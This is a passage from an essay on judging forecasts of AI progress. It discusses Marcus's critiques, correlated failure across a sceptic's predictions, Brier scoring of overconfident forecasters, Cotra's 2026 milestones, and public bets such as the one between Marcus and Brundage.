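The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a current example. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but compares it to Deep Blue because both, in his view, used brute force in a special-purpose way. He points out that Alpöge guided the work for months. The proof also relied on the proof checker Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Hundreds of people or more had built that library over several years, and it is little use in business or biology.

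These are good reasons to doubt that the same approach will soon transform medicine. The comparison with Deep Blue is much weaker, because Claude is a general-purpose model. Marcus also seems to have changed his standard. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make this sort of progress in mathematics, and Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". But Marcus had predicted in 2024 that methods with checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have.

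Marcus was more careful in October, when OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he wrote that the new system might be a real step towards general intelligence or might have no generality at all, and that OpenAI had published too little about its method for anyone to tell. A critic who says this could also name the result outside mathematics that would settle the question.

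### Slow feedback and selective memory

How well experts judge depends more on the kind of task than on the kind of expert. According to a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Armstrong and colleagues reproduce, experts do better when the task repeats, when they can break the problem into parts, and when they find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day. Lighthill predicted in 1973 what would happen to robot research within 25 years. He died in 1998, the year that period ended, so he had no chance to learn from the result and try again.

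During a long wait, people can also forget what they said, and they tend to remember having been right. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise judging only the words a forecaster published at the time and ignoring later explanations.

Memory of other people's forecasts is selective in another way, because striking failures make good stories. Many people who have heard of Dreyfus know that a chess program beat him, but far fewer know how much of his list held up for the next forty years. Few people quote those who said in 1975 that there would be no robot housemaids by 1985. Optimists' failures also get remembered this way, as with the highly publicized predictions that AI Forecast Ledger collects.

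Yudkowsky's own examples have the same weakness. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. These stories show that an invention can seem remote even to the person who is about to make it, but not how often that happens. To estimate that, we would also need to count the inventors who said "fifty years" and were right, and Yudkowsky accepts that there were some.

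### Ten tasks and one obstacle

Counting every forecast would not be enough, because some may amount to the same forecast. The numbers in this example and the next are invented.

Suppose there are ten tasks that machines can't do, and that after ten years they still can't do any of them. One theory gives each task a 10 per cent chance of falling to machines in a decade. A rival theory says 50 per cent. If the ten tasks are independent of each other, their survival favours the lower figure by

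(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 357 to 1

Now suppose that a single obstacle protects all ten, so they stand or fall together. Their survival is then one observation instead of ten, and it favours the lower figure by only

0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 to 1

Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should now estimate the chance that machines will master a given task in the next decade at about 10 per cent if the tasks are independent, or about 24 per cent if they share an obstacle.

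Riddles, translation and ambiguous sentences, all on Dreyfus's list, require knowledge of context. They looked like separate problems, so for decades machines' failure at each one seemed to confirm that he was right about the others. Large language models then acquired enough of this knowledge for all three within a few years. His predictions failed together because they rested on the same assumption, which statisticians call correlated failure.

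Real tasks are rarely linked so completely. Machines mastered chess long before riddles, and they still can't do most plumbing. The strength of a real record therefore lies somewhere in the wide range between 1.8 and 357.

### Why overconfidence can look good for forty years

A common way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability *p* that a forecaster stated and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

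Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

At the start of every decade, two forecasters each estimate the probability that machines will still be unable to do each of ten tasks when the decade ends. One always says 95 per cent and the other 80 per cent. Machines can do none of the tasks by the end of the fourth decade and all ten by the end of the fifth.

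| Forecast that a task is safe | Score in each of the first four decades | Score in the fifth | Average over all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1825 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

For the first forty years, the confident forecaster's score is sixteen times better, and anyone choosing an adviser on past results would choose that forecaster. The next decade reverses the order. The cautious forecaster knew no more about when machines would manage the tasks, but machines couldn't do them in four of the five decades, so no fixed probability would have scored better than 80 per cent did.

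The result depends on when the collapse comes. The two forecasters would have tied if one decade in eight had been bad, and the confident one would have won if the tasks had lasted longer than that.

### What a sceptic can reply

A sceptic is right to count a long record of survival as evidence, even when all the tasks share one obstacle. Five decades without a failure favour the lower figure in the earlier example by 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1. Someone who ignored this record because machines might improve suddenly would have been wrong in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000.

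A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay compares forecasting AI to rolling a die. If you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a one, you should always expect to need twenty more rolls. Past failures don't change that estimate, because you know how many sides the die has. But if you don't know, a long run without a one is a good reason to think it has many. AI forecasters are in the second position, so the sceptic's record is evidence.

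The weakness of this reply is that the odds may change. Companies now spend far more on computing power than anyone did in 2000, and the research is different too. The rate at which these arguments survived when a few hundred people worked on small machines is therefore a poor estimate of the rate now.

Sceptics are also right that people overreact to single breakthroughs. As Marcus says, many people wrote in 1997 that Deep Blue would change the world, and it didn't. More recently, Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were shaking his profession. Wiblin had recorded a video on why experts expected general machines later than they had a year before, but by the time he published it, many of them were moving their dates earlier again. The agents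 did improve that winter, so some change of mind was reasonable. But a forecaster who reverses a ten-year forecast after two months of news was probably too confident to begin with.

### Naming something machines won't do

At a conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that general machines were very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years.

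After a silence, two panellists answered, more hesitantly than before. One said that no robot would put away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said that no program would reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles on which the best score was then 50 to 60 per cent. Within months, a program scored about 70 per cent.

Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists were not relying on any model of how the field would progress when they spoke of decades. He argued that anyone who can say what will still be impossible after ten more years of research should also be able to make many weaker predictions about the next two years.

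His argument is good but not conclusive. He asked for the *least* impressive thing, which means finding the exact limit of what machines will be able to do, and a person can be sure that a task is far beyond that limit without knowing where the limit is. The panellists also had a reason to keep quiet, because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room and might have set a team to work on whatever they named.

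Both answers turned out to be right. When Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017, about one of the two years was left, and no system passed 80 per cent on the standard set of schemas until 2019. That was within about a year of the deadline, which is a small margin, and the margin for the dishes was much larger.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, did roughly what Yudkowsky had asked. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she listed five tasks that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year, and put the chance that it could at about 20 per cent for each. They included organizing a wedding for 100 guests, making a ten-minute film good enough for a festival, and writing a publishable paper for a leading mathematics or computer science journal from scratch. She put the chance at about 80 per cent for each of five easier tasks.

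Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of August. AI had progressed fastest in mathematics. She had expected it to solve the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got full marks on the whole paper. But she could find no agent that had organized a child's birthday party from start to finish, which was on the easier list, and she was sure none had organized a wedding. Overall, AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted.

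The prediction about the journal paper caused an argument. Agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that no agent could explain its results well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, and decided that AI had met the prediction in spirit. Even someone who takes this much care can leave out a detail that later matters in judging whether the prediction came true.

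Cotra did not automatically raise her estimates for more extreme outcomes, such as AI taking over nearly all AI research, because she had chosen her tasks partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The same bias affects any attempt to make these arguments testable. AI is likely to succeed first at tasks that can be described precisely enough to score, so a list of them will make machines look closer to doing whole jobs than they are.

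### Writing a claim that someone can score

A claim needs six parts before anyone can score it properly: a task, a threshold, a date, the help the machine may have, a judge and a probability. The table rewrites two claims in this form, one made by Bar-Hillel in 1960 and a more recent one by Marcus. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Marcus (2026) suspected in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that there would be "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". The details and probabilities added in the table are made up, and neither man has endorsed them.

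| Part | Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Marcus, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original claim | Machines will not match qualified translators in the foreseeable future | There will be many problems with open-ended tasks |
| Task | Translate 50 new Russian physics articles into English | Organize ten real weddings of about 100 guests, from finding the venue to the seating plan |
| Threshold | The machine's version is at least as good as a qualified translator's for half of the articles | Eight of the ten couples would use the agent again |
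| Date | End of 1980, 2000 and 2030 | End of 2027 |
| Permitted help | Any computer and program; nobody edits the text before or after | Any model on sale, with general-purpose software, for no more than a human planner's fee; the couple may answer questions and sign contracts, but nobody corrects the agent's work |
| Judge | Three physicists who don't know which version is which | Three wedding planners whom a sceptic and an optimist choose together, after interviewing the couples |
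| Probability that machines succeed | 2%, 10% and 40% | 25% |

Three dates are much more informative than one. Three dates from Bar-Hillel would have shown whether he meant "not soon" or "never", which he left unclear. Giving three dates also avoids the problem with Brooks's "no earlier than" dates.

People most often forget to specify what help the AI may receive. If two people had bet in 2024 on whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2030, both could claim the money after November 2026, one because Claude supplied a crucial idea and the other because a mathematician guided it for months. A limit on cost matters for the same reason. Cotra's rule was that an AI may spend about what a person would charge for the same work, which is sensible if the claim is about jobs.

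The rewritten claims are narrower than the originals. An agent could plan weddings well and still fail at most open-ended work, so a fair test of what Marcus suspects would need perhaps ten tasks as different as planning a wedding, organizing a house move and handling a small lawsuit.

### Bets

Betting forces two people who disagree to settle these details together, but an offer that nobody accepts is less useful. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, June 2022) challenged Musk over his forecasts of general AI. Two years later, when Musk predicted AI smarter than any person by about the end of 2025, an investor offered to raise another of Marcus's bets to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). Musk apparently accepted neither offer.

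A bet can also give feedback before its deadline if other people forecast the result. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who thought general machines were further off than many of their friends did, offered to bet at even odds that at most one advance on a list would happen before 2026. One item was a score above 80 per cent in every subject of a broad exam for language models. By February 2025, traders in the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8 per cent chance of winning.

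The best-specified public bet on generality is between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms on 30 December 2024. By the end of 2027, AI must be able to do eight of ten tasks:

- follow a new film, and answer questions about it without inventing anything
- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality
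- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

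*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage. If AI manages eight of the tasks by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. Each task may use about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of preparation, and ten completely separate systems would not count. The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help, and the proof task requires success on twenty papers out of twenty. A panel that both men accept will judge the results. They left out physical tasks because they didn't want the bet to depend on progress in hardware.

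The stakes show how confident Brundage was. A bettor who risks $20,000 to win $2,000 breaks even at a probability of

20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 0.91

So if Brundage cared only about the money, he should have thought he had at least a 91 per cent chance of winning. The odds are almost no guide to what Marcus believed, since the bet was attractive to him if he put Brundage's chance anywhere below that. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

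The bet is still open. On 3 September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That looks too strict for films and novels, which current models handle fairly well. Marcus has an interest in the answer, and the panel has not ruled. The Riemann proof would not count as a discovery with little human involvement. The Navier–Stokes proof is a stronger candidate, but the judges would have to decide whether mathematics is science and whether OpenAI's agents started from Buckmaster's idea.

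Marcus is probably still ahead, because Brundage can miss only two tasks. Brundage needs at least one of the three prize-winning feats, and if he gets only one, he needs all seven of the other tasks. If each of those seven had an independent 90 per cent chance, the chance of getting them all would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. The real chance would be higher, because most of the seven depend on models making fewer mistakes and so aren't independent.

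Marcus could easily win this bet and still lose the one he offered Musk in 2022, in which AI needs only three successes.
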